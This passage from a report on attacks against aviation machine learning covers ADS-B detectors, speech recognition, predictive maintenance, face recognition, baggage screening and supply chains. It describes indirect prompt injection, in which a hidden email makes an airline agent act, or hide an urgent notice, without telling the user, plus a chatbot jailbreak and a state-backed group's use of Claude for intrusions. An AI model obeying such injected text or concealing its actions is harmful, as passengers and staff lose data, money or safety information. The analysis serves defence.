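Ngamboé, Marrocco and colleagues (2025), in *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B*, therefore added a second stage. Their model first learned to predict genuine OpenSky traffic and then trained on labelled examples of drift, in which each message added 82 feet to the altitude error, 1.9 knots to the speed error or 1 degree to the heading error. On new flights with the same kinds of attack, its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, was 98.9%, and its false-alarm rate was 1.2%. On an attack that it had not trained on, in which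 the aircraft appeared to stop in mid-air, F1 fell to 91.0% and the false-alarm rate rose to 3.6%.

The drifts in this test soon became large. OpenSky supplied the data at ten-second intervals, so after 13 reports, or about two minutes, the altitude was wrong by more than 1,000 feet, the usual vertical distance between airliners. The model examined 50 reports at a time, enough for the error to reach 4,100 feet. It took 7.26 seconds to give an answer. That is within the 5 to 12 seconds a rotating radar takes to refresh its picture, but Ngamboé and colleagues consider the model less suitable where controllers must decide quickly.

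Ying and colleagues built a detector, SODA, that examines the radio waveform instead of the flight path. It caught 99.34% of false messages from a ground transmitter, with a false-alarm rate of 0.43%. However, they recorded the genuine messages outdoors and the false ones in a chamber built to absorb radio echoes. The model may have partly learned to distinguish the chamber from the open air, so it could be less accurate against an attacker outdoors.

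Many detectors face a similar problem because researchers have few recordings of real attacks. *Automatic dependent surveillance-broadcast (ADS-B) anomalous messages and attack type detection* built its dataset from OpenSky and a free air traffic simulator. *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) reports high accuracy against GNSS spoofing, but the attacks came from the researchers' own generator, and a real attacker may behave differently.

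### Why most alarms would be false

Researchers usually test detectors on data in which false flights are common. In one of Ngamboé and colleagues' datasets, half the flights in each training and test set contained the attack the model had to find. False flights are normally very rare in real traffic, so a larger share of alarms would be false there, even if the detector's error rates stayed the same.

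Take 10,000 flights of which one is false, and a detector that catches 99% of false flights and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False flights | about 1 | about 0 | 1 |
| Genuine flights | about 100 | about 9,899 | 9,999 |

Suppose a detector checks about 10,000 flights, one of which is fake, and flags the fake one along with 1% of the genuine ones. Only one of its roughly 101 alarms is correct, so a controller who sees an alarm should still think it about 99% likely that the flight is genuine. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. Controllers who check a hundred genuine flights for each fake one may well stop taking the alarms seriously.

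Judging each message separately makes false alarms a bigger problem. An aircraft that sends two messages a second sends 7,200 in an hour, and SODA's false alarm rate of 0.43% would flag about 31 of them on a genuine flight. A working system would have to combine many results before alerting anyone.

A second, independent check can greatly reduce false alarms. Multilateration, for example, locates a transmitter by comparing when its signal reaches several ground stations. If this check also caught 99% of false flights and wrongly flagged 1% of genuine ones, it would reduce the 100 false alarms to about one, and roughly half of the remaining alarms would be real. Multilateration can't expose GNSS spoofing from the transmitter alone, but it can show that the aircraft isn't where it reports being.

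The base rate also varies from place to place. During GNSS spoofing like that seen around Delhi, many aircraft may report false positions at once, and a much larger share of the alarms will then be real.

### Attacks on the detectors

Attackers can also target the machine-learning models used to detect false data. *Adversarial Attacks against Deep-Learning-Based Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Models* tested this on four detectors trained on 50 OpenSky flights. The researchers used full knowledge of each model to choose small changes to the data from 40 other flights. Before the attack, the detectors wrongly flagged 5% to 9% of genuine data. Under the strongest attack, they flagged 91% to 94%.

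The attack made all the data look more abnormal, so the share of false data that the detectors missed fell from 8–11% to 2–4%. The danger is that controllers would ignore or switch off a detector that raised an alarm for nearly every aircraft, and an attacker could then send ordinary false data.

Changes designed for one detector also reduced the accuracy of the other three by 29% to 37%, so an attacker might not need a copy of the exact model in use. Adding attacked flights to the training data brought accuracy back to 75–78% under the strongest attack. This recovery is modest, since half the test data was genuine and flagging everything would give 50% accuracy.

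This attack would be considerably harder to carry out on live traffic. The attacker would have to alter reports from real aircraft, not just add new ones. To change each report, the strongest method also used reports from up to six steps later, or about a minute in data recorded every ten seconds, and an attacker would have to predict these.

Shi and colleagues describe the opposite attack, in which small changes to a false message make a detector accept it. They also mention model theft, but outsiders normally can't see a control centre's alarms, so copying its detector would probably require a public version or help from an insider.

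### Poisoning recorded traffic

Anyone with a suitable receiver can record ADS-B signals, which makes them convenient as training data but also exposes that data to tampering. An attacker could broadcast false tracks near a receiver for weeks, or join a volunteer network and submit invented reports.

Poisoned training data could teach a trajectory predictor that aircraft on a certain route turn where they do not. It could also make a detector treat false tracks as normal, or raise the detector's alarm threshold. Suppose the scores for genuine traffic average 10 with a standard deviation of 2. A threshold three standard deviations above the average would be 16. If 5% of the records are false and score 30, the average rises only to 11, but the standard deviation rises to about 4.8 and the threshold to about 25. An attack that scores 20 would then no longer raise an alarm.

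The attacker needs enough false records to affect the model, which is difficult in a worldwide collection but easier for a route with few flights. Several receivers may also have picked up the same aircraft, and their records can contradict a false report. Ying and colleagues suggest building the training set at ground stations with radar, so that the station can check each message against radar before adding it.

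Poisoning may also be unintentional. GNSS spoofing aimed at something else leaves false positions in the traffic records, and if a developer does not remove these positions before training a detector on the records, the detector may classify similar ones as normal.

### Speech recognition on the radio

Controllers give most instructions by voice. The pilot repeats the important parts (the read-back), and the controller listens for mistakes. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023), which describes a project that collected 5,000 hours of these calls, cites earlier research that found errors in one in 100 to one in 16 communications.

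Speech recognition turns calls between pilots and controllers into text for archives, safety analysis and controller training, and can also check read-backs. The model in *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (2026) transcribes both speakers, picks out the call sign, the command and its value, and compares them. In one example, the pilot left out part of the call sign but repeated the new radio frequency correctly, so the model found no error. It found an error in another recording. These two examples show how the method works but not how often it would be wrong.

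*Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) uses transcribed radio calls to help predict where an aircraft is going, so a wrong transcript could lead to a wrong prediction even if every position report is correct.

Noise and accents cause speech recognition errors even without an attacker. *ASTRA* (2026), a paper on a training simulator unrelated to the European project of the same name, tested speech models on controllers with Western and Singaporean accents. General models did poorly, and the simulator's adapted system still had error rates of 20% to 35%. These rates do not show how dangerous the errors are, because one wrong runway or heading can change the meaning of an otherwise accurate transcript (*An Eight-Layer Framework for Synthetic ATC Speech Generation*, 2026). If a model gets each important word right 95% of the time,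 and the errors are independent, it will get all the important words right in an instruction with eight of them only about two-thirds of the time.

Crafted audio contains sounds chosen to mislead the model. Much of the research concerns Whisper, a public speech model from OpenAI that several aviation projects have adapted. *Controlling Whisper* reports 2024 experiments in which a single attack, effective across many recordings, made the model translate when its operator had set it to transcribe. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Shen, 2025) studies attacks that suppress part of a transcript. In a read-back checker, such an attack could remove the incorrect number that the checker is meant to catch.

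Most of these attacks feed the altered recording directly to the model. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, notes that people can usually hear the attacks that still work after passing from a loudspeaker to a microphone. Aviation radio would add noise and remove some frequencies, which should make the attack even harder. Pilots and controllers would also probably notice strange sounds on the channel.

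A cloned voice is a simpler threat because it doesn't need to deceive the speech model. AIN (2025) reports that the audio engineer Andrew Logan warned at the 2025 DEF CON security conference that an attacker could imitate a controller and give false clearances to cross runways in bad weather. Aviation voice radio is unencrypted, and a speech model would transcribe the false clearance accurately. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that the FAA cannot detect all threats to its radio spectrum in real time, according to *US aircraft communications with FAA ‘incredibly insecure,’ senator says* (Shepardson, 2026).

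Read-back offers some protection because the real controller can cancel a false clearance on hearing the pilot repeat it, though on a runway there may be only seconds to do so. Ghazanfari and colleagues also warn that an attacker may mask genuine transmissions, so the controller might never hear the read-back. An automatic checker that compares instructions with replies could miss the attack even with perfect transcripts, because the two match when a pilot correctly repeats a false instruction. To detect the attack, the checker would also need a direct recording from the controller's microphone, which would show that the controller never gave the instruction.

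## How can the AI used by airlines and airports be attacked?

On the ground, airlines and airports use machine learning to predict faults, answer questions, recognise passengers and screen bags. Most attacks on these systems would cause delays, fraud or loss of privacy. An attack could also affect flight safety if it caused engineers to miss a fault, led staff to act on false technical information, or let a dangerous item through screening. In each case, a person or another check would normally have to fail as well.

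### Predictive maintenance

Sensors on an engine record its temperatures, pressures, vibration and speed during each flight. The airline sends these records to the engine maker or another supplier, which runs a model in the cloud (on computers in a remote data centre). The model compares the records with the histories of earlier engines and estimates how likely a part is to fail or how long it will last. The airline's planners then decide whether to inspect the part.

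An attacker could change the readings, the histories, the model, or the advice on its way back. *Multi-Fault Diagnosis Of Industrial Rotating Machines Using Data-Driven Approach* (2022), a review of research on industrial machinery, lists poisoning, evasion, backdoors and model theft as the attacks that affect industry most.

In the simplest kind of poisoning, the attacker changes the labels on old records. Suppose 400 past engines showed a certain vibration pattern, and 20 of them had a damaged bearing. A model trained on these records would estimate a 5% risk of damage for engines with that pattern. If the airline inspects every engine with an estimated risk above 3%, it will inspect the next engine with this pattern. An attacker who relabels 12 of the 20 damaged bearings as sound lowers the estimate to 8 in 400, or 2%, and the airline no longer inspects the engine. Twelve changed labels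 are easy to miss among tens of thousands of records, but comparing the training data with the original workshop reports would reveal them.

Tampering with new readings is an evasion attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities* (2021) tested this attack on several models that judged the health of a bearing, using a method similar to the one in the runway example. The worst-affected model's F1 score fell to 0.52 out of 1, while the score of a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, fell by only 0.17.

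*Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)* (2020) applied similar methods to models that predict the remaining life of jet engines. In its scenario, an attacker attaches a device to the aircraft's internal data network to bring maintenance forward or delay it. Someone with that much access to an aircraft could cause harm in simpler ways, so the airline's data store or its account with the supplier is probably a more realistic entry point.

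Early maintenance costs money and takes healthy aircraft out of service. Delayed maintenance could lead to an engine failure, but only if several other safeguards also failed. Airlines carry out scheduled inspections regardless of what the model predicts, and cockpit instruments may show the problem before the part fails. The scheduled inspections offer less protection if an airline uses the model's predictions to justify inspecting less often.

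Airliners can also fly on one engine, so losing the other is usually survivable. However, the same model normally monitors both engines, so an attack that hides a type of fault on one could hide it on the other. The worst plausible outcome is therefore the same kind of fault on both engines, which is very unlikely but is what having two engines is meant to prevent.

### Assistants and agents

A language-model assistant receives the airline's instructions, the customer's message and any documents it has looked up as a single piece of text. It cannot always distinguish instructions from information in that text. An agent is an assistant that can also act, for instance by changing a booking or paying a refund.

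A prompt injection is direct when the attacker types the instructions into the conversation, and indirect when the attacker hides them in an email or document. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that an indirect attack does not need a specific target, because the same email sent to a thousand people can mislead every agent that summarises it.

The harm this does depends on what the agent is allowed to do. *AI in travel security* (Cook, 2026), an article from the AI vendor Parloa, describes a hypothetical agent that rebooks thousands of passengers after a storm. The agent reads their booking records, reauthorises payments, checks loyalty balances and reassigns seats across six systems. An attacker who took control of it could misuse these permissions to steal refunds and loyalty points, copy passport details or cancel bookings on a large scale.

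Data can also leak through ordinary questions. Many assistants use a single account with access to every customer's records, so the booking system treats every request as coming from the same trusted user. If nothing outside the model checks that the customer owns the booking, a persuasive message may be enough to obtain another customer's details.

The closest transport example comes from rail, where the security firm Pen Test Partners bypassed the restrictions on the train operator Eurostar's chatbot and extracted internal system information, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Eurostar maintains that the chatbot had no connection to customer accounts and put no data at risk, according to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*. A developer of Promptfoo, a tool for testing language models, argued under the name mldangelo that most of the findings were not vulnerabilities,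 because a vulnerability requires a breached security boundary and demonstrated harm. Pen Test Partners warned that the flaws would matter more if Eurostar later linked the chatbot to bookings, so both sides agree that the danger depends largely on what the chatbot can access.

### How often prompt injection works

Researchers have measured prompt injection in general tests, none of which involved an airline's or airport's system. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on another, with 464 participants and 13 models. In most of the second competition's scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it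 in its final answer.

Anthropic's 2026 safety report on Claude Fable 5.1 includes a test that replayed attacks collected in such competitions and another that used a program to attack the same tasks it had trained on.

| Test | Kind of attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Direct | 5.7% |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Indirect | 27.1% |
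| Dziemian and colleagues | Indirect, usually hidden from the user | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |
| Anthropic, replayed attacks | Indirect, within 15 attempts | 1.0% for Fable 5.1; 9.2% for the best model from another developer; 24% to 53% for most others |
| Anthropic, trained attacker | Indirect, coding tasks | 56.9% of attempts on Fable 5.1; 12.8% with an added filter |

The rows are not directly comparable. The 2025 competition recorded about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, a rate of only 3.4%, so its percentages must come from a different way of counting or averaging. The gap between direct and indirect attacks is probably more informative than either figure. It was widest for prohibited actions, where direct attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and indirect ones 36.8%.

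Attack success rates also change with the test. In July 2026, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reported a 2.0% success rate within 15 attempts for attacks on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's later report gives 4.8% for the same model, on a version of the test with 670 more attacks and nine more scenarios.

Real attackers usually know less than those in the tests. Dziemian and colleagues let participants see the conversation and told them exactly which action to cause, and they regard their results as an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn. But a real attacker can try many times. If each email has a 0.5% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 emails works is about 63%. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has already found live websites with hidden instructions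 meant to cause unauthorised transactions and data leaks.

Schneier thinks prompt injection cannot be prevented in general, although developers are getting better at blocking specific cases. A reader commented on his post that this might be true only of current designs, which read everything as a single stream of text. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) also treats prompt injection as a continuing problem with no single fix. An airline therefore has to assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what the agent can do when that happens.

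The worst plausible outcomes of an attack on a customer assistant are large-scale fraud, a leak of passenger data or widespread disruption. An attack on an assistant used by engineers or crew could affect safety. In one of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, a marketing email makes an agent mark an urgent message as read and leave it out of its summary. The same method could hide an urgent inspection notice from a maintenance planner, who would have no reason to look for it. An assistant could also give an engineer the wrong limit for a worn part. Engineers are supposed to work from the approved manual, and they would see the error if they opened it instead of relying on the assistant's summary.

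### Face recognition at the airport

A face recognition model turns a photograph into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. The software can treat two templates as arrows and measure the angle between them. It accepts a match if

cos(angle) ≥ t

where t is a threshold chosen by the operator. Identical templates have an angle of 0 degrees and a score of 1. A higher threshold stops more impostors but also rejects more genuine passengers.

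India's Digi Yatra uses face recognition to let passengers through airport checkpoints. Digi Yatra Foundation's *Digi Yatra Privacy Policy* (2024) describes how the not-for-profit operator handles the data:

1. The passenger enrols in a phone app with Aadhaar, India's national identity number, and takes a selfie. The software compares the selfie with the Aadhaar photograph, then deletes that photograph.
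2. The app stores a digital credential containing the selfie on the phone.
3. Before each trip, the passenger agrees to send the credential and boarding pass to the departure airport.
4. The airport uses the credential to recognise the passenger at its checkpoints and keeps its copy for up to 24 hours after departure.

The policy's storage rules cover the selfie but do not mention the templates that software calculates from it. In a reply to Parliament, the Ministry of Civil Aviation (2024) stated that there is no central store of passengers' personal data. This design leaves no national database of faces for an attacker to steal, but phones and airport systems remain targets. A stolen face image is also a lasting problem because people cannot change their face as they would a password.

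Srinivas Kodali, a researcher with the Free Software Movement of India, told BOOM that the 24-hour deletion limit was only a claim and that users could not know whether airports kept to it. A study set up by the government think tank NITI Aayog called for the policy to spell out all its deletion rules, according to Rediff's *Digi Yatra Policy*.

In a presentation attack, an impostor shows the camera a photograph, a screen image or a mask of an enrolled passenger. The attack may succeed even when the matching model works correctly, because the picture does look like the passenger. The defence is a separate check for a live person, which may use depth, movement or the way skin reflects light. Kodali considers face recognition easier to breach than fingerprints because photographs are easy to obtain.

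A morphed photograph blends two people's faces so that it matches both. If their templates are 80 degrees apart, their score is 0.17, so neither person can pass as the other when the threshold is 0.5. A blend whose template lies halfway between them is 40 degrees from each and scores 0.77 against both, so it matches both people. Real morphs rarely fall exactly halfway, but a morph works as long as its score against each person is above the threshold.

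Morphing is easiest where applicants supply their own photographs for identity documents. To use it against Digi Yatra, two people would need to get a morph into one of their Aadhaar records or make the app accept one instead of a live selfie. If the app accepted the morph, the credential would contain a face that matched both people. The foundation's policy provides for one full audit and two smaller ones each year, but includes no results of tests against masks, screens or morphs.

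An impostor may also match a passenger by chance if a checkpoint compares each face with those of everyone expected that day. With a false-match rate of one in a million per comparison and 20,000 passengers, the chance of matching someone is about 2%. If travellers scan a boarding pass first, the checkpoint makes only one comparison for each.

The worst plausible outcome is that someone enters the terminal or boards under another person's name, perhaps to avoid a watch list. This would be a serious security failure, but the impostor would still have to be searched for weapons. An attacker who made the system unavailable would cause queues while staff checked documents by hand.

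### Baggage screening

X-ray machines produce the images in which a trained detector looks for prohibited items, and a human inspector normally makes the decision. A material weakens the X-ray beam according to

I = I₀ × exp(−μx)

where I₀ is the original strength, I is the strength that gets through, x is the material's thickness and μ measures how strongly it absorbs X-rays. Ink has almost no thickness, so I stays close to I₀ and a printed pattern disappears from the image. The shape of a piece of metal remains visible.

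Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *X-Adv*, therefore designed small metal objects whose shapes mislead a detector. They calculated the shapes using a detector they knew in full, and a search program chose where to put the objects without covering the prohibited item. They then printed 16 objects in iron, packed them with ordinary belongings and made 80 images on a commercial scanner of a type common in stations and airports. The table gives detection scores out of 100 for two detectors.

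| Metal objects | DOAM detector | Faster R-CNN detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.35 | 95.35 |
| In the best position | 33.16 | 24.67 |
| Slightly shifted and rotated | 50.97 | 57.38 |
| In random positions | 76.17 | 75.57 |

The shape of the metal mattered more than its presence. In a separate digital test of DOAM, unshaped objects lowered the score from 74.02 to 67.79, while objects with designed shapes lowered it to 23.05. Position also mattered, and because bags are bumped and turned before they reach the scanner, an attacker would be unlikely to get the best-position result reliably.

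These scores overstate how often an item would get past an inspector. Liu and colleagues mainly tried to make the detector mislabel items, so a knife labelled as scissors counted as a successful attack even though the inspector would still see a warning. They studied hiding items completely as a separate, harder attack. They also had to use their own detectors because the scanner maker keeps its software secret. The physical tests covered only scissors and three kinds of knife, so the results provide little evidence about guns or explosives.

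*CRaFT-XDet* (2026) cites X-Adv as evidence that detectors remain vulnerable and notes that heavy clutter and differences between scanners also reduce accuracy. A smuggler might therefore make detection less accurate by packing a cluttered bag.

The worst plausible outcome is a weapon in the cabin, or a prohibited battery that catches fire in the hold. Inspectors who examine every image can still spot an item that the detector misses. If an airport shows them only the bags that the detector flags, they may never see it.

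### The supply chain they share

The suppliers for these four uses may depend on the same models, software and data centres, even though the uses look unrelated. Companies that need a large model usually start with a pretrained one, which another organisation has trained on general data, and adapt it with a smaller dataset of their own. A backdoor in the original model can survive this adaptation.

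Software libraries are a more conventional risk. A tampered library runs with the same access as the program that uses it, so an attacker may be able to read passenger records or alter maintenance advice without deceiving the model. An intruder who takes control of a cloud host may reach several customers' data, and an outage can stop all their services. CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026) warns that a weakness in one component, cloud service or supplier can have cascading effects. ATC News' *Cybersecurity central to industry's digital transformation* (2026), an article on the airline association IATA's work, describes supply-chain attacks on aviation as increasingly common.

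Suppose ten airlines each use a supplier with a 1% chance a year of suffering a serious attack. If they use ten different suppliers and the attacks are independent, all ten airlines will almost never be hit in the same year. If they share one supplier, the chance of that happening is 1%, although the average number of airlines affected each year is the same. A shared supplier is also a more attractive target, but it may be able to afford better security. In 2025, an attack on check-in software disrupted several European airports at once because they shared it.

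When a maintenance supplier trains a model on pooled records from many airlines, it is harder for false records from one airline to change the model. But if they do change it, every airline using the model receives the wrong advice.

Changing supplier does not immediately settle who has had access to which data. Republic World (2024) reported that, after privacy concerns about its former vendor Dataevolve, the Digi Yatra Foundation said it had removed the company completely and that no service provider could see users' data. The foundation's later policy lets technical support partners see system logs, which contain match scores without personal details, and users' messages to customer support, which may contain personal details.

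A supplier can also change which model answers a request. When a safety filter flags certain requests to Claude Fable 5.1, an older model answers instead. In Anthropic's test with the trained attacker, the older model answered about 64% of requests, and every successful attack was against it. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. The filter reacts mainly to cybersecurity content, so an airline's booking assistant would probably trigger it much less often. Even so, if an airline tests only the model named in its contract, an untested model may process some of its customers' emails.

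## Have such attacks happened?

There is no confirmed public case of an attack on a machine-learning component in service with an airline, airport or air traffic service. Criminals have attacked other aviation systems many times, but some of the worst disruption of recent years came from faults rather than attacks. It can be hard to tell the two apart in the first hours of an outage.

### Attacks on machine learning

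None of the nearest cases was a real attack on an AI system in aviation. The umbrella patterns that lured drones were part of a research experiment, and the chatbot that Pen Test Partners got around belonged to a train operator. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay compensation because its chatbot had given a customer wrong advice about bereavement fares. The customer had asked an honest question, so this was an error, not an attack.

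Most incidents never become public. Mana (2025) cites figures from EUROCONTROL's cyber response team that show 6,320 reported events in aviation for 2023. According to another presentation by Mana, only 90 of these (about 1.4%) were reported publicly. Many of the rest were probably minor, but they could include an attack on an AI model.

The lack of public cases is good evidence that no attack on a model has caused major disruption, because an attack that stopped flights would be hard to hide. But it is weak evidence that nobody has tried one, since even the victim could easily miss a quiet attack. If a smuggler used shaped metal to get a knife past a baggage detector, the detector would record a clear bag, and the airport's network logs would show no intrusion. Someone who copied a model by querying it would leave only a long list of queries.

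### Attacks on other aviation systems

The attack on Collins Aerospace in September 2025 used ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until someone pays. Collins makes MUSE, which lets airlines share check-in desks and boarding gates. Its parent company, RTX, learned of the attack on 19 September, according to RTX's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors. The affected systems ran on customers' networks, outside RTX's. The notice does not mention AI.

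DW's *Airport cyberattacks* (2025) lists Berlin, Brussels and London Heathrow as the main airports affected. DW reported that the three airports had 1,105 departures scheduled that Saturday and that, by an early count, 29 departures and arrivals had been cancelled. The disruption then grew at Brussels, which asked airlines to cancel about half of Monday's departures.

Berlin's central system came back online on 5 October, 16 days after the attack, according to dpa's *Berlin airport systems fixed after cyberattack two weeks ago* (2025). The airport then reconnected airlines in stages, and in the meantime they checked passengers in by hand or with other companies' technology. Almost all flights were operating by 2 October, but there were still queues and undelivered baggage, according to Flughafen Berlin Brandenburg's *Update on cyber attack on BER service provider* (2025). Britain's National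 Crime Agency arrested a man in his forties in connection with the attack and released him on bail.

Data thefts disrupt flights less but can affect far more people. Hawaiian Airlines, WestJet and Qantas all reported cyberattacks in June 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Cyber turbulence ahead as airlines strap in for a security crisis*. All three kept flying. The Qantas intruder reached a customer service platform through a call centre and took the records of about 5.7 million people, which criminals published that October. Recovery time is not a useful measure of such thefts, because an airline can lock an intruder out within days but cannot get the data back. The FBI warned at the time of the attacks that the group Scattered Spider was targeting airlines by impersonating employees and persuading help desks to let them in, a method that requires neither the attacker nor the airline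 to use machine learning.

India's civil aviation minister, Ram Mohan Naidu, told Parliament in December 2025 that GNSS spoofing around Delhi the previous month had affected some flights using satellite-based procedures to approach runway 10. Their crews switched to contingency procedures, and flights to runways with conventional radio aids continued normally. The authorities asked India's radio-monitoring agency to find the source. Spoofing had already occurred near the border with Pakistan, where the government counted 465 cases of interference between November 2023 and February 2025, mostly around Amritsar and Jammu. The false signals deceived ordinary receivers, and any effect on a trained model would have been incidental.

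Lists of incidents sometimes include laboratory work. Help Net Security, for example, describes how Swiss and Italian researchers used specialised equipment in a controlled setting to produce false warnings in TCAS II, the collision avoidance system that airliners carry today. The experiment showed a real weakness, but nobody had attacked an aircraft.

### Failures with no attacker

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The update made a program try to read a 21st value from a list of 20. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many computers by hand. Delta took about five days to recover and cancelled around 7,000 flights. In India, some passengers received handwritten boarding passes. CrowdStrike uses machine learning to recognise malicious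 software, but this fault was in conventional code and the data that configured it.

Delhi's message-switching system failed on 6 November 2025, within days of the spoofing, and many people suspected a link. The system passes flight plans to air traffic controllers, who had to process them by hand while it was down. The failure delayed more than 800 flights. The Airports Authority of India blamed a technical fault and had the system working again by the evening of 7 November. The system is conventional software, with no trained model to attack.

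The grounding of flights across the United States on 13 November 2026 also raised suspicions about AI, because the FAA had finished extending SMART, its traffic planning tool, nationwide only two days earlier. According to the agency's account in Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds flooded the network and disrupted radar feeds and radio at 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports. Departures stopped for more than four hours, and the roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air all landed safely. Operators cancelled 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the grounding.

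A flood of this kind resembles a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker overwhelms a system with traffic. Engineers traced this one to two of the FAA's own sites, one in Texas and one in Arkansas, and the network stabilised when its contractor, L3Harris, blocked them. The FAA found no sign of a cyberattack.

The accounts of the cause have changed since then, and the parties still disagree about who was at fault:

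- Officials first blamed ageing equipment, as Ryan (2026), in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, reported that evening.
- L3Harris blamed two types of router that could not work together, and a recent switch from copper wire to fibre that made the problem worse, according to Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*.
- The head of the FAA told Congress on 1 December that the cause was a new router installed on a flawed fibre line, according to AP's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026).
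- Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators a day later that L3Harris had configured the router wrongly and that monitoring of the network was inadequate. Duffy also accepted that the FAA should have supervised the company better. His department has asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris, which says it will cooperate, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026).

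All four explanations place the fault in the FAA's own network. Duffy ruled out SMART on the first evening, before anyone knew the cause, on the grounds that it has no connection to the systems that process radar data for controllers. The later findings about the router support him.

### Attackers who use AI

Criminals can use AI to attack an airline that has no machine learning of its own. IATA warns that AI can write personalised phishing emails, imitate real people and automate the search for targets, according to ATC News. AI can also find flaws in software and help an attacker exploit them.

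The best-documented case so far is from outside aviation. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, which it described as technology companies, banks, chemical makers and government agencies. The model did 80% to 90% of the work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded.

There is less evidence about aviation. A passage on threats to aviation in a 2026 Council of the EU document describes attackers' use of AI as "increasingly apparent" but gives no count or example. The 2025 annual report by CTAC, a threat analysis team, covers all sectors and found that criminals used AI less than forecasters had expected. Both can be true if use grew from a low level.

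AI can also cause disruption indirectly. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that companies are hurrying to patch the growing number of flaws AI tools find, and that rushed patches can break things. It covers a week of outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the FAA and the US National Security Agency. The government saw "zero" indication that these were linked or malicious. The US director of national intelligence attributed the security agency's outage to patching of this kind, but nobody has offered that explanation for the FAA's.

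Slow patching gives operators' attackers more time to use a flaw that AI has found, but an update sent to every computer at once can cause widespread failures, as CrowdStrike's did. CERT-In's 2026 blueprint is India's response to this kind of threat.

### What the "600%" measures

Many articles state that cyberattacks on aviation rose by 600% in a year. The figure comes from *Aviation sector sees 600% year-on-year increase in cyberattacks* (2025), a press release from Thales, which sells cybersecurity products. Despite the title, its summary applies the figure only to ransomware. The only count it gives is 27 major attacks in the 16 months from January 2024 to April 2025, so readers cannot calculate the increase from it.

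A 600% increase means seven times as many attacks. Even if all 27 fell in the later year, the earlier year would have had only about four. Yet Mana counts 108 ransomware attacks on aviation in 2023 alone, so Thales was evidently counting a small selection of cases. With a starting figure that low, a few extra attacks or a more thorough search could produce a huge percentage increase.

The figure became less precise as others repeated it. *Cyber attacks on aviation have increased by 600%*, published by one of Thales' own units in August 2025, dates the 27 attacks to "last year" in one paragraph and to the full 16 months in another. In November 2026, ATC News carried an IATA article that applied the 600% to cyberattacks in general, without mentioning ransomware.

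EUROCONTROL's figures are more useful because they cover several years.

| Year | Reported events of all kinds | Ransomware attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | not given | 119 |
| 2022 | 2,700 | 97 |
| 2023 | 6,320 | 108 |
| 2024 | 8,630 | about 42, with analysis unfinished |

Reported events more than doubled between 2022 and 2023, while ransomware attacks rose by 11%. Mana notes that more organisations contribute reports every year, which probably explains much of the growth in reported events. The team was still working through the 2024 data, so that year's low ransomware figure does not show that attacks fell. Neither column shows how many events involved machine learning.

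### Whether attacks on models will grow

Many in aviation security expect ordinary intrusion and supplier failure to remain the main risk. The Council of the EU still ranks cybercrime as the leading threat, and notes that political activists disproportionately aim denial-of-service attacks at airports because airports are so visible. Aerospace America's review of 2025 lists disruption from suppliers and interference with satellite navigation among the year's main pressures. Mana finds that most ransomware attacks on aviation come through the supply chain. Part of the reasoning is that a criminal who can lock an airport's check-in system and demand money has little reason to study its baggage detector.

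Others expect attacks on models to increase as aircraft and ground systems become more autonomous. Ghazanfari and colleagues, for example, already treat printed patches as a realistic threat to air taxis. An attacker who fools an advisory tool usually also has to fool the person reading it. If the system acts by itself, the attacker only has to fool the model, which makes the attack more worthwhile.

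The record so far supports the first view, but it comes from a period when few models in aviation could act without a person's approval. It is also weak evidence about air taxis that are not yet in service. The change may come sooner in customer service, where a thief could get money directly from an agent that can issue refunds, and prompt injection costs almost nothing to try. An airline might at first record such thefts as ordinary refund fraud, so they would be missing from any count of attacks on AI.

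## Which technical defences work, and how far?

No available defence makes a trained model safe against every attack. Adversarial training and mathematical proof can make a model harder to mislead, but they mostly protect against small changes to its input. They do little against a false input that looks normal, such as a spoofed position, so operators also need checks outside the model. Other sensors, conventional software and people can provide these checks, though all three can also fail.

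### Adversarial training

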